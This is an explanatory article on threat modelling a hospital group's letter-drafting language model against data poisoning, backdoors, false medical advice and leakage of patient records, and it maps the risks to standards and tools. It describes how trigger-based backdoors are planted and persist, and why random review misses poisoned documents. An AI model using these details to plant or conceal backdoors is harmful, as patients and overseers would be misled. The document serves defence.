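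Analysts should record the reason for each deletion. Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* does this for a small program that recognises pictures of huskies. Microsoft's threat modelling tool proposed 96 threats to the program. The article marks one of them, that someone might upload masses of mislabelled pictures, as not applicable because the program didn't learn from users' pictures. Anyone who later made the program learn from those pictures could see from the recorded reason that the threat now applied.

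### The two-column matrix

The matrix records harm to the data set separately from the effect on the model. A primary breach, marked P, is one that the attack causes directly. A secondary breach, marked S, may follow from a primary one.

| Attack | Harm to the data set | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider plants a backdoor through web pages | None | Integrity (P), availability (S) |
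| An outsider publishes false medical advice | None | Integrity (P) |
| An outsider replaces public articles | Integrity (P), availability (S) | Integrity (P) |
| Records staff edit letters to plant a backdoor | Integrity (P) | Integrity (P), availability (S) |
| A labeller marks urgent letters as routine | Integrity (P) | Integrity (P), availability (S) |
| An engineer adds mislabelled copies of one patient's letter | Integrity (P) | Confidentiality (P), integrity (S) |
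| An intruder copies the letters | Confidentiality (P) | None |
| An intruder encrypts the training file | Availability (P), integrity (S), confidentiality (S) | Availability (S) |
| A doctor extracts other patients' letters from the model | None | Confidentiality (P) |
| A supplier alters the pretrained model to store letters | None | Integrity (P), confidentiality (P) |

Some of these marks are debatable. Encrypting a file also changes it, so someone could call the loss of integrity primary. Which property is marked primary matters little as long as the row includes both, because each can then get its own requirement.

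Marchal and colleagues' table has separate columns for the training data, the model and its predictions. It lists poisoning as a threat to the integrity of all three and to the availability of the predictions. The hospital group's doctors see only the predictions, so its analyst combines the last two columns. A group that sold its model to other hospitals might prefer to keep the model and its predictions separate.

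With only one column in the matrix, the rows for backdoors in web pages and for replaced articles would both start with "integrity". The usual control for a loss of integrity is a hash, which works well for replaced articles. But an attacker's own web page is poisoned from the start, so it would pass every later check against a hash made at download, and the analyst might consider the row finished. "None" in the data column means that comparing the data with an earlier version won't help, so the group has to choose its sources more carefully, look for suspicious content or test the model.

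### Requirements, controls and tests

Each important cell in the matrix needs a testable requirement. Marchal and colleagues end their analysis with requirements such as "machine learning models MUST be resilient against poisoning attacks". This requirement doesn't specify the attack or how much damage is acceptable, so an auditor couldn't tell whether the hospital group's model met it.

The analyst writes requirements for every primary breach, since each concerns a highly rated property or would be expensive to repair. The thresholds below are examples, and the group's doctors would have to agree to those that affect patients.

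| Attack | Requirement | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor through web pages | A backdoor in 250 pages changes the rating of at most 5% of letters that contain the trigger | Filter the pages and train on the letters last | Plant a harmless backdoor in a trial run |
| False medical advice | Drafts contain at most 5 more harmful statements per 2,000 than those of a model trained without the web pages | Keep provenance records, use known publishers and check drafts automatically | Doctors compare drafts without knowing which model wrote them |
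| Replaced articles | Every article matches its published hash | Check hashes at download | Replace 20 articles and see if the software rejects them all |
| Edited letters | Every letter matches the version its doctor signed | Sign a hash of each letter and a list of all the letters | Change 20 letters, delete 20 and see if the software reports all 40 |
| False labels | At least 95% of wrong labels reach a doctor before training | Have two people label each letter separately, with a doctor to settle disagreements | Slip in 100 wrong labels |
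| Mislabelled copies | No two letters that share 90% of their text have different labels | Remove duplicates just before training | Add 20 slightly altered copies |
| Theft of letters | No labeller can copy more than 50 letters a day | Store letters in a separate area and show labellers one at a time | Try to export 100 letters from a labeller's account |
| Encrypted file | Staff can restore the approved file within three days | Keep an offline copy and a signed list of its contents | Restore it every six months, after a colleague has secretly changed 20 letters |
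| Extraction from the model | An attack identifies at most 1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and no private passage is recoverable in 1,000 attempts | Remove duplicates and use differential privacy for the letters | Audit the model for leaks |
| Altered pretrained model | Nobody can recover any of 1,000 invented letters after a trial fine-tuning | Record the model's origin and train it to predict only the labels | Let testers with full access to the trial model try |

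Several controls depend on who carries them out. If one labeller could write, check and approve a label, the three stages would make no difference. The software must therefore assign the two labellers at random and hide each one's answer from the other. Two labellers working together could still agree on false labels, but they couldn't choose which letters they both received.

*SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a framework for building security into machine learning projects, assigns the data pipeline to a data engineer and the security tests to a different specialist. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work similarly for hospitals. The developer documents where the data came from, the hospital's IT security team verifies it, and a clinical committee oversees the evaluation of the model's performance.

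Goh and colleagues recommend recording which systems the letters came from and what period they cover. This takes little effort and can save a lot of work. If the group discovers that someone edited letters at one hospital in March, it can remove those letters and retrain, instead of doubting all 200,000.

### Testing for a backdoor before the real training

Running the trial of a harmless backdoor on all 10 million documents would be expensive, but experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that a smaller trial could be enough. They fine-tuned two existing models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. For Llama, they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the success of the attack still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The group could therefore put 250 poisoned pages among 100,000 clean ones and expect the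 attack to be about as strong as in the full training file. The smaller trial's results may not apply to the filters, because the poisoned pages might be easier to detect in the smaller set.

The same experiments support training on the letters last. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, the backdoor almost disappeared after the model had trained on about 100,000 clean examples. The hospital group has 200,000 letters, so it could train on the web pages first and hope that the letters would weaken any backdoor. This costs nothing extra, but it makes poisoned letters more dangerous, because an attack at the end of fine-tuning was very effective with 100 or more poisoned examples. Goh and colleagues cite research by Anthropic in which backdoors survived the usual safety training, so the group still needs to test the finished model.

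Adding clean data, which the OWASP AI Exchange lists as a control, is less promising because a backdoor depends so little on the share of poisoned data.

### Testing for false advice and leaks

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and others replaced 0.001 per cent of a training set with medical misinformation. That would be about 100 average-length documents in a file the size of the hospital group's. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers to hostile prompts rose by 4.8 per cent, while the model's scores on standard tests didn't change.

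The group's own comparison of drafts might miss an increase of that size. If 200 of 2,000 drafts from the model without the web pages contained a harmful statement, a rise of 4.8 per cent would add only about ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The doctors would learn more by choosing letters about subjects that attract misinformation, such as vaccines, and comparing many drafts on each.

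Alber and others also tested an automatic check that compares a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established medical facts and how they relate. It caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful answers, and 81.3 per cent of its alarms were correct. If harmful statements are much rarer in the hospital group's drafts than in that test, a larger share of the alarms would be false, and the doctors might start to ignore them.

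For the leakage audit, the group leaves 10,000 randomly chosen letters out of the training file. A tester then runs a membership inference attack on these letters and on 10,000 that the model was trained on. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the attack can wrongly identify ten of the omitted letters as training data. With only 1,000 omitted letters, it could wrongly identify one, so a single unusual letter could change the result.

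Differential privacy with ε = 1 for each patient would keep the true-positive rate below about 0.3 per cent at that false-positive rate, well within the requirement. If that makes the drafts too poor to use, the group could choose a larger ε and rely on the audit, but it should record that the audit covers only the attacks the tester tried. Removing duplicates is worth doing in either case, because doctors often copy paragraphs from a patient's previous letter, and repetition can make a text easier to extract. Abtahi and colleagues point out that privacy rules can make it harder to compare records from different patients, so the group should check that it may search for duplicates. The group also repeats the audit after adding each control, because one control can weaken another.

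### Why a random sample finds so little

A manager might suggest a simpler plan, in which staff read 10,000 randomly chosen documents before training and look for anything suspicious. That sounds thorough, but it would probably miss an attack that uses 250 documents, the number that worked for every size of model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch. If staff review n of N documents, and k of the N are poisoned, the chance that they see at least one poisoned document is very nearly

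P = 1 − (1 − n/N)^k

With n = 10,000, N = 10 million and k = 250, this is 1 − 0.999^250, or about 22 per cent. In nearly four out of five cases, the staff would find nothing and might conclude that the file was clean. To find the sample needed for a 95 per cent chance, the analyst rearranges the formula:

n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/k))

The answer is about 120,000 documents. Reading them at one minute each would take one person 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

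| Documents in total | Documents reviewed | Chance of seeing at least one of 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10,000 | 22% |
| 10 million | 120,000 | 95% |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 92% |
| 200,000 | 10,000 | More than 99.9% |

The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that staff recognise every poisoned document they review. They would notice a page of gibberish, but *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes "clean label" attacks, in which the poisoned data has to pass human inspection. If staff recognised only half of the poisoned documents, they would have about a 12 per cent chance of catching at least one by reviewing 10,000 documents, and would need to review about 240,000 for a 95 per cent chance.

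The figure of 250 is also uncertain. The fine-tuning experiments stopped at 100,000 clean examples, a hundredth of the number the hospital group uses. Abtahi and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough to compromise a medical model. With 100 poisoned documents, a review of 10,000 would find at least one only about 10 per cent of the time. With 500, it would find at least one about 39 per cent of the time.

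The analyst can improve the odds of finding poisoned pages by sampling websites instead of pages. Suppose the web pages come from 40,000 sites, and the attacker has put all 250 poisoned pages on five new sites that contain nothing else. Staff who read one page from each site would be sure to see five poisoned pages, and would read only a third as many pages as in a random sample of 120,000. But if the attacker hid 50 poisoned pages among 5,000 ordinary ones on each of the five sites, staff would have only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing any.

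Sampling works much better on small collections. A review of 10,000 letters would almost certainly include at least one of 250 poisoned letters, and a doctor could compare the text with the patient's record. Each extra web page in a training file makes a poisoned one harder to find. If the group cut its training file to 1 million documents, the chance that a sample of 10,000 includes a poisoned one would rise from 22 to 92 per cent.

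A sample is still useful for estimating common problems, such as the share of pages that are out of date. If staff find a poisoned document, engineers may be able to search the other 10 million for its trigger phrase. But a review of 10,000 documents that finds nothing suspicious shouldn't count as meeting the requirement on backdoors.

### Remaining risks and reasons to reopen the analysis

After the group has put the controls in place and run the tests, the analyst ranks the remaining attacks, first by the rating of the property that each one breaches, then by how many people could carry it out, and then by how long it might go unnoticed. This simple order is enough to start with, though some organisations simulate their risks with tools such as ThreatFinderAI.

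Backdoors in web pages rank first because anyone can publish a page, the possible harm is high, and the trial covered only a trigger the testers had thought of. Abtahi and colleagues estimate, from judgement rather than measurement, that hospitals would typically take 6 to 12 months to detect a poisoned model. An altered pretrained model ranks second. It would be just as hard to notice, but far fewer people could supply one. False labels come next because there are few labellers and a doctor sees the disagreements. Extraction by hospital doctors ranks lower because many of them can already open the letters in the record system, where the hospitals log their access. An encrypted file is last because staff would notice it the same day and could restore a copy.

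The husky program's threat model lists the deletion of its training pictures as a fairly low risk, because anyone could download them again, but suggests testing whether this would be quick. The hospital group should be more cautious about its web pages. Some will have changed or disappeared since the first download, so only a stored copy can restore the file that the group approved.

The ranking also suggests a cheaper way to deal with the greatest risk. The group could train a trial model without the web pages and ask doctors to compare its drafts with the original model's. If the drafts are about as good, the group can drop all 6.8 million pages, which would rule out the two attacks that depend on them. If they are worse, the group could keep only pages from a few hundred publishers it knows.

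Some changes would make the mapping out of date, even if every control still worked. The group should reopen the analysis if:

- Patients or outside companies get access to the model. The insurer could then query it, so membership inference goes back on the list.
- The model starts to learn from doctors' corrections. All 3,000 doctors, and anyone who steals a doctor's password, could then influence the training data.
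- The group adds notes from outpatient visits. Fake patients would no longer need a hospital stay to get their stories into the file.
- The group begins to remove patients' letters from the model on request. It would then have to consider attacks in which a deletion activates a backdoor.
- The model gets permission to act, for example by booking appointments. A backdoor could then do harm before a doctor had seen the draft.
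- The group changes its contractor, its pretrained model or its list of websites. The access table would no longer be correct, and the tests of the old supplier's work would say little about the new one's.
- Researchers show that a much smaller number of documents is enough, or a test fails. The thresholds in the requirements may then be too generous.

People outside the security team make most of these decisions. A manager may see opening the model to patients as a new service, and a lawyer may see approving deletions as paperwork. The analyst should therefore assign each event to a named person who would hear about it in advance and has the authority to delay the change until someone has updated the matrix.

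## Use in standards, law and practice

The hospital group's analyst could organise the matrix however she liked, but regulators, customers and standards bodies ask about the same attacks in their own terms and seldom arrange their texts by confidentiality, integrity and availability. Mapping the matrix to an official text can help her work out which attacks the text covers.

### Guidance from the NSA, CISA and their partners

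*AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from the NSA, CISA and FBI in the United States and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It is advice rather than law. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance.

The guidance covers six stages of handling data, from planning a system to monitoring it in use. It concentrates on three risks: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data (poisoning) and data drift, in which the data a model receives in use gradually diverges from its training data. Drift can happen without an attacker, and the supply chain section also covers accidental errors in data. The guidance therefore helps custodians with problems such as mistyped labels, which NIST's taxonomy of attacks excludes.

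Most of the guidance's ten recommended practices are easy to assign to a property. Tracking where data came from, checking hashes and signing every revision protect integrity. Access controls, encryption, secure deletion and differential privacy mainly protect confidentiality. None of the ten is about backups, although the guidance adopts a definition of data security that includes protection against unauthorised destruction. If an intruder deleted the hospital group's labels, the group could have followed all ten practices and discovered the deletion, but still have to wait five months for the contractor to write the labels again.

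The guidance from NSA, CISA, FBI and partners recommends that whoever changes a record should sign the new version. If a records clerk edited letters to plant a backdoor, the signatures would identify the clerk, but they would be valid, so checking them would not flag the edits. The guidance also recommends a signed database to which staff can only add entries, so that nobody can secretly change earlier ones. This makes it difficult to erase records when patients ask. The guidance allows for deleting older material, but only because it is no longer relevant.

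The guidance suggests that buyers of pretrained models ask the developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. A developer could honestly certify this about a model with an undiscovered backdoor. The certificate also wouldn't cover data traps added to the model after training.

### Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act turns some of this into a legal duty for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 15(5) requires them to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

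- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which the Act defines as manipulation of pretrained components used in training
- inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks
- flaws in the model.

This list mostly names specific attacks, but "confidentiality attacks" names the property breached. Because poisoning is named directly, the duty applies without anyone having to decide whether 300 flipped labels breach integrity or availability. "Confidentiality attacks" is vaguer. It presumably includes extracting a patient's letter from a model, but a developer could dispute whether it includes inferring what share of the patients come from one district.

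The article is less clear about an intruder who encrypts the training file but leaves the finished model working, because that attack does not alter the model's outputs or performance, at least until the next training run. It is also unclear whether "unauthorised third parties" covers a labelling contractor, who has permission to write labels. The list of measures includes poisoning without specifying who carries it out, so a cautious developer would guard against insiders too.

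These duties were due to apply to many systems from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

### ETSI, ISO and NIST

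Standards give developers more detail than the law does. In April 2025, ETSI, a European standards organisation, published a specification on AI security with 13 principles, which expand into 72 more specific ones, across five phases of a system's life (ETSI, 2025). ETSI has since turned the specification into a full European Standard, EN 304 223, which is free to download. ETSI says national standards bodies approved it by vote. The Estonian standards body, EVS (2025), lists the standard as valid from 31 December 2025 and lists no EU directive or regulation for it, so following it may not be enough to comply with Article 15.

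ISO/IEC 27090 is an international guide to security threats against AI systems, such as data poisoning and model theft. ISO (2026) lists the first edition as published in October 2026. The commentary site ISO27001security described the draft as having about a page on each threat, with its possible consequences and ways to detect and mitigate it. An analyst who starts with confidentiality, integrity or availability would therefore need a mapping from that property to the threats to find the right pages.

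NIST's Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, takes a third approach. It applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI, with headings for outcomes such as identifying assets, protecting them and recovering from incidents. One lower-level outcome is that an organisation protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of stored data. This covers ransomware and deleted records, but not a web page that was poisoned before anyone downloaded it, because nobody altered the stored copy after the download.

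### How ThreatFinderAI looks up threats

Software can do some of the work of matching assets to attacks. von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, present ThreatFinderAI, a free tool that works roughly as follows:

1. The user names a key asset and the property that matters most for it, such as the confidentiality of customer data.
2. The user draws the system from a library of 72 symbols, each of which stands for a type of asset.
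3. The tool reads the assets from the drawing and looks up threats to them in catalogues from ENISA, the OWASP AI Exchange and MITRE ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI.
4. The user decides which threats apply. The tool highlights those that affect the key asset or property, and suggests controls.
5. For the risks that remain, the user estimates how often each might occur and what it would cost, and the tool simulates the losses.

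The property chosen in the first step strongly affects the rest of the analysis. In a case study, a law firm wanted a language model to draft objection letters. It chose confidentiality because a legal adviser would check every letter and staff could still write letters by hand. The tool found ten assets but displayed only the four that mattered for confidentiality. It suggested six threats to the customer data, and three remained after the user excluded those that arise during development. The hospital group rated both confidentiality and integrity as high, so its analyst would have to review the threats at least twice.

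An expert gives low and high estimates of the cost of one event and of the number of events for the simulation. The tool fits a probability distribution to each pair of estimates, with a long tail for very expensive events, and draws from the distributions 100,000 times. The table shows the law firm's estimates and the results in Swiss francs. The "expected" loss is the median, and the other two results are the 20th and 80th percentiles.

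| Risk | Events in ten years | Cost per event | Optimistic | Expected | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection fine | 0–2 | 10,000–100,000 | 69,162 | 139,647 | 233,629 |
| Loss of customers | 0–5 | 100,000–500,000 | 1,177,150 | 1,822,151 | 2,667,088 |
| Legal dispute | 0–1 | 200,000–300,000 | 0 | 292,027 | 582,141 |

These results look too high. The experts expected at most one legal dispute, costing at most about 300,000 francs, yet the median simulated loss is 292,027 francs. The paper also calls the losses annual, although the estimates cover ten years. Von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove such estimates correct without better data on AI risks, and they see the simulation mainly as an aid to discussion. Even for that purpose, the hospital group should check the results against its own estimates.

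### A trial with seven participants

von der Assen and colleagues also tested whether people without security training could use the tool to recreate an expert threat model. The system was a real platform, still in development, for sharing clinical data and training models on it. Four experts in security, AI security and data science had studied it without the tool and found 44 threats. Seven participants then watched a video tutorial, learned about the platform and made their own threat models with ThreatFinderAI. The experts judged the results.

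| Participant's degree | Knowledge of AI | Found all relevant threats | Usability score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data science | Practical | Yes | 55 |
| Data science | Practical | Yes | 70 |
| Software systems | Theoretical | Yes | 85 |
| Software systems | Theoretical | No | 52.5 |
| Information systems | Little or none | No | 52.5 |
| Pharmacy | Little or none | Yes | 75 |
| Law | Little or none | No | 45 |

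Four of the seven found all the threats, including a pharmacist who had struggled to identify the assets. All seven chose the same key assets and properties as the experts, so the three who missed threats must have made their mistakes at a later step. Those three gave the tool its lowest usability scores, which may mean they had trouble operating it rather than understanding the threats.

The test was easier than it sounds because the tool's catalogue of 96 threats included all 44 that the experts had found. A participant who accepted every suggestion could have found all the relevant threats without understanding any of them. The paper notes that users still have to discard less relevant threats, but doesn't report how many irrelevant ones each participant kept. For the hospital group, a list of 96 threats with no reasons for keeping or deleting them would be little better than the original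 catalogues.

Also, nobody in the trial attempted the same task without the tool, so it is unclear whether the pharmacist would have done as well or much worse with a printed copy of the OWASP guide.

### How the diagram changes the list

In a 2025 case study, *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Jaal and Bahsi applied STRIDE by hand to a healthcare system. Sensors measure patients' blood sugar, heart rate and blood oxygen, and a phone app sends the readings to a medical institution, which uses them to train and run a model.

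STRIDE assigns threats to each part of a data-flow diagram according to its type. An external entity, such as a patient, can be subject only to spoofing and repudiation, while a data store can be subject to tampering, repudiation, information disclosure and denial of service. Some earlier studies had drawn the model as an external entity, so they could not identify tampering with the model or stealing it as threats with this method. Jaal and Bahsi drew the institution's model storage as a data store, which let them identify both threats.

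They found 18 threats to the machine learning parts of the system. Eight were attacks on machine learning, such as poisoning and membership inference, and ten were conventional, such as intercepting patient data on the network. Including both kinds addresses a weakness of mappings that cover only one, because a conventional attack often precedes an attack on machine learning. For example, an attacker might pose as the software that prepares the data to replace the labels.

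The result still depends on where the analyst draws the trust boundaries. Jaal and Bahsi assumed that organisational procedures would protect the model between training and final adjustment, so they didn't look for threats there. They did examine the labelled data on its way to training, because different teams might handle it. An analyst at the hospital group who trusted all four data engineers would likewise leave out the row about mislabelled copies.

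Four experts from Jaal and Bahsi's professional networks reviewed the list and agreed that the threats were relevant. One also mentioned backdoors and another mentioned insiders. The analysis had not identified either as a separate threat, but Jaal and Bahsi accept that both could apply to parts of the system. A survey like this can show that a list contains few irrelevant threats, but it reveals omissions only if a reviewer happens to think of them.

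### Scores for feasibility and impact in FRAME

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, propose a way to rank attacks on machine learning for a particular system. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire about one type of attacker, such as a customer or an employee. It asks how easily that attacker could change the training data or the labels, how often the owner retrains the model, and how severe 11 different kinds of harm would be. In simplified form, the score for each attack is

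risk = 10 × feasibility × success rate × impact

Feasibility combines the conditions that the attack needs, and if one of them is impossible, the risk is zero. The success rate comes from published experiments on similar systems. The impact combines the severity, from 0 to 1, of each harm that the attack causes. The formula printed in the paper multiplies (1 − severity) for all the harms, which would make a more severe attack score lower. The text says that impact rises with severity, so the intended formula is presumably

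impact = 1 − (1 − severity₁) × (1 − severity₂) × …

If a labeller's attack on the hospital group's model causes two harms, with severities of 0.8 and 0.5, the impact is 1 − (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.5), or 0.9. With a feasibility of 0.6 and a success rate of 0.8, the risk is about 4.3 out of 10.

Like NIST, FRAME classes backdoors and targeted attacks as integrity breaches, and attacks that cause wrong outputs for every input as availability breaches. These labels aren't part of its formula. The owner grades each harm separately, so two analysts who disagreed about whether a ruined model is unavailable would still get the same score. This is a practical way around the dispute, but FRAME covers only attacks on machine learning, so ordinary theft and ransomware need other methods.

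The success rates are a weaker part of the method. A language model extracted them from papers, and Shapira and colleagues checked 50 records by hand and found an average accuracy score of 0.8. More than 80 per cent of the records concern integrity and only 4 per cent concern availability, so estimates for attacks on availability are based on less evidence. Researchers are also more likely to publish attacks that work, which may make the rates too high.

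Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six real systems, including an email malware filter and a model that ranks product reviews. Three experts gave its rankings of attacks an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy. However, they agreed on their answers as a group, after seeing FRAME's rankings. The test would have been harder if each expert had first ranked the attacks alone.

FRAME can also recalculate the risks after the owner adds a control. For the review model, training on deceptive inputs cut the top attack's score from 5.984 to 1.795 and left the availability and privacy scores unchanged. Shapira and colleagues assume here that the control has no side effects. Some defences weaken another protection, so the owner would need to answer the relevant questions again rather than just multiply one score.

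### Lists of threats that software compiles

Catalogues of attacks need updating as researchers publish new ones. For *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) used a system based on GPT-4o to extract attack techniques, weaknesses and the affected stages of development from more than 300 scientific articles. They collected 93 threats: 26 from MITRE ATLAS, 12 from a database of AI incidents and 55 from the research literature. They report that ATLAS lacked several of these, including leaks of data that a model has memorised.

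That could help the hospital group notice when its matrix is out of date. But the threats are arranged by technique and stage, so an analyst would still have to decide which property each one breaches and whether anyone could carry it out. She should also check the categories before copying them, because the paper gives GPT-2, a language model, as an example of a convolutional neural network, which is a different design used mainly for images.

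### Which properties practitioners worry about

In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) asked 12 professionals to rate their concern about each property on a scale from 1 to 5. The professionals were more concerned about confidentiality and integrity than about availability. They considered information disclosure and tampering the most critical of the six STRIDE threats.

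Respondents may have shown little concern about availability because the questionnaire defined it as access to information whenever someone needs it. A respondent who feared that poisoning would make a model useless would probably have reported that under integrity, whereas NIST would count it under availability. The survey therefore gives little reason to neglect indiscriminate poisoning. Kakkad and colleagues acknowledge that their twelve respondents, many of them with ties to Carnegie Mellon University, are too few to represent the industry.

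They also report that people with a security background were more concerned about attacks on machine learning. The evidence for this is doubtful, because the question they used to measure concern, as printed, asks whether machine learning is essential in today's computing.

### Whether research assumes too much access

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), compared the assumptions behind six well-studied attacks with the way 271 practitioners used AI. All six could apply in practice, but researchers often assumed the attacker had access to information that outsiders seldom have. A mapping drawn from research papers could therefore lead the hospital group to spend money defending against attacks that few outsiders could carry out, and to neglect the risk of a stolen password.

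One reply is that attackers can get access by conventional means. Jaal and Bahsi point out that an attacker might bypass a query limit and then copy a model by querying it. Someone who has stolen a data engineer's password may know as much as the white-box attacker in a research paper. This is a reason to analyze conventional attacks and machine learning attacks together, but it doesn't mean that such access is common.

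For poisoning, the objection is weak when the data comes from public web pages but stronger when it consists of a hospital's labels, which few people can change. It also applies to some extent to membership inference, because few outsiders have the records that the likelihood ratio attack needs. The hospital group's list of capabilities already accounts for these differences. FRAME's feasibility score does something similar with numbers, but its accuracy is limited by what the owner knows about the attacker.

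### Comparing systems with and without a mapping

ThreatFinderAI's trial, Jaal and Bahsi's survey and the evaluation of FRAME assessed whether a list of threats was complete, relevant or sensibly ranked. None measured whether a system was harder to attack afterwards. Even an excellent list might not improve security, because the organisation might never act on it or its usual security checks might already have covered the same threats.

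In a controlled comparison, researchers could give two sets of teams the same system to protect and the same budget. One set would use a mapping of attacks to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the other a plain list of attacks. Independent testers who didn't know which method a team had used would then try to poison the data, extract records and delete files. The researchers would record the number of successful attacks, the time each team spent and any unnecessary controls. They would need many teams, because one skilled analyst could make either method look good.
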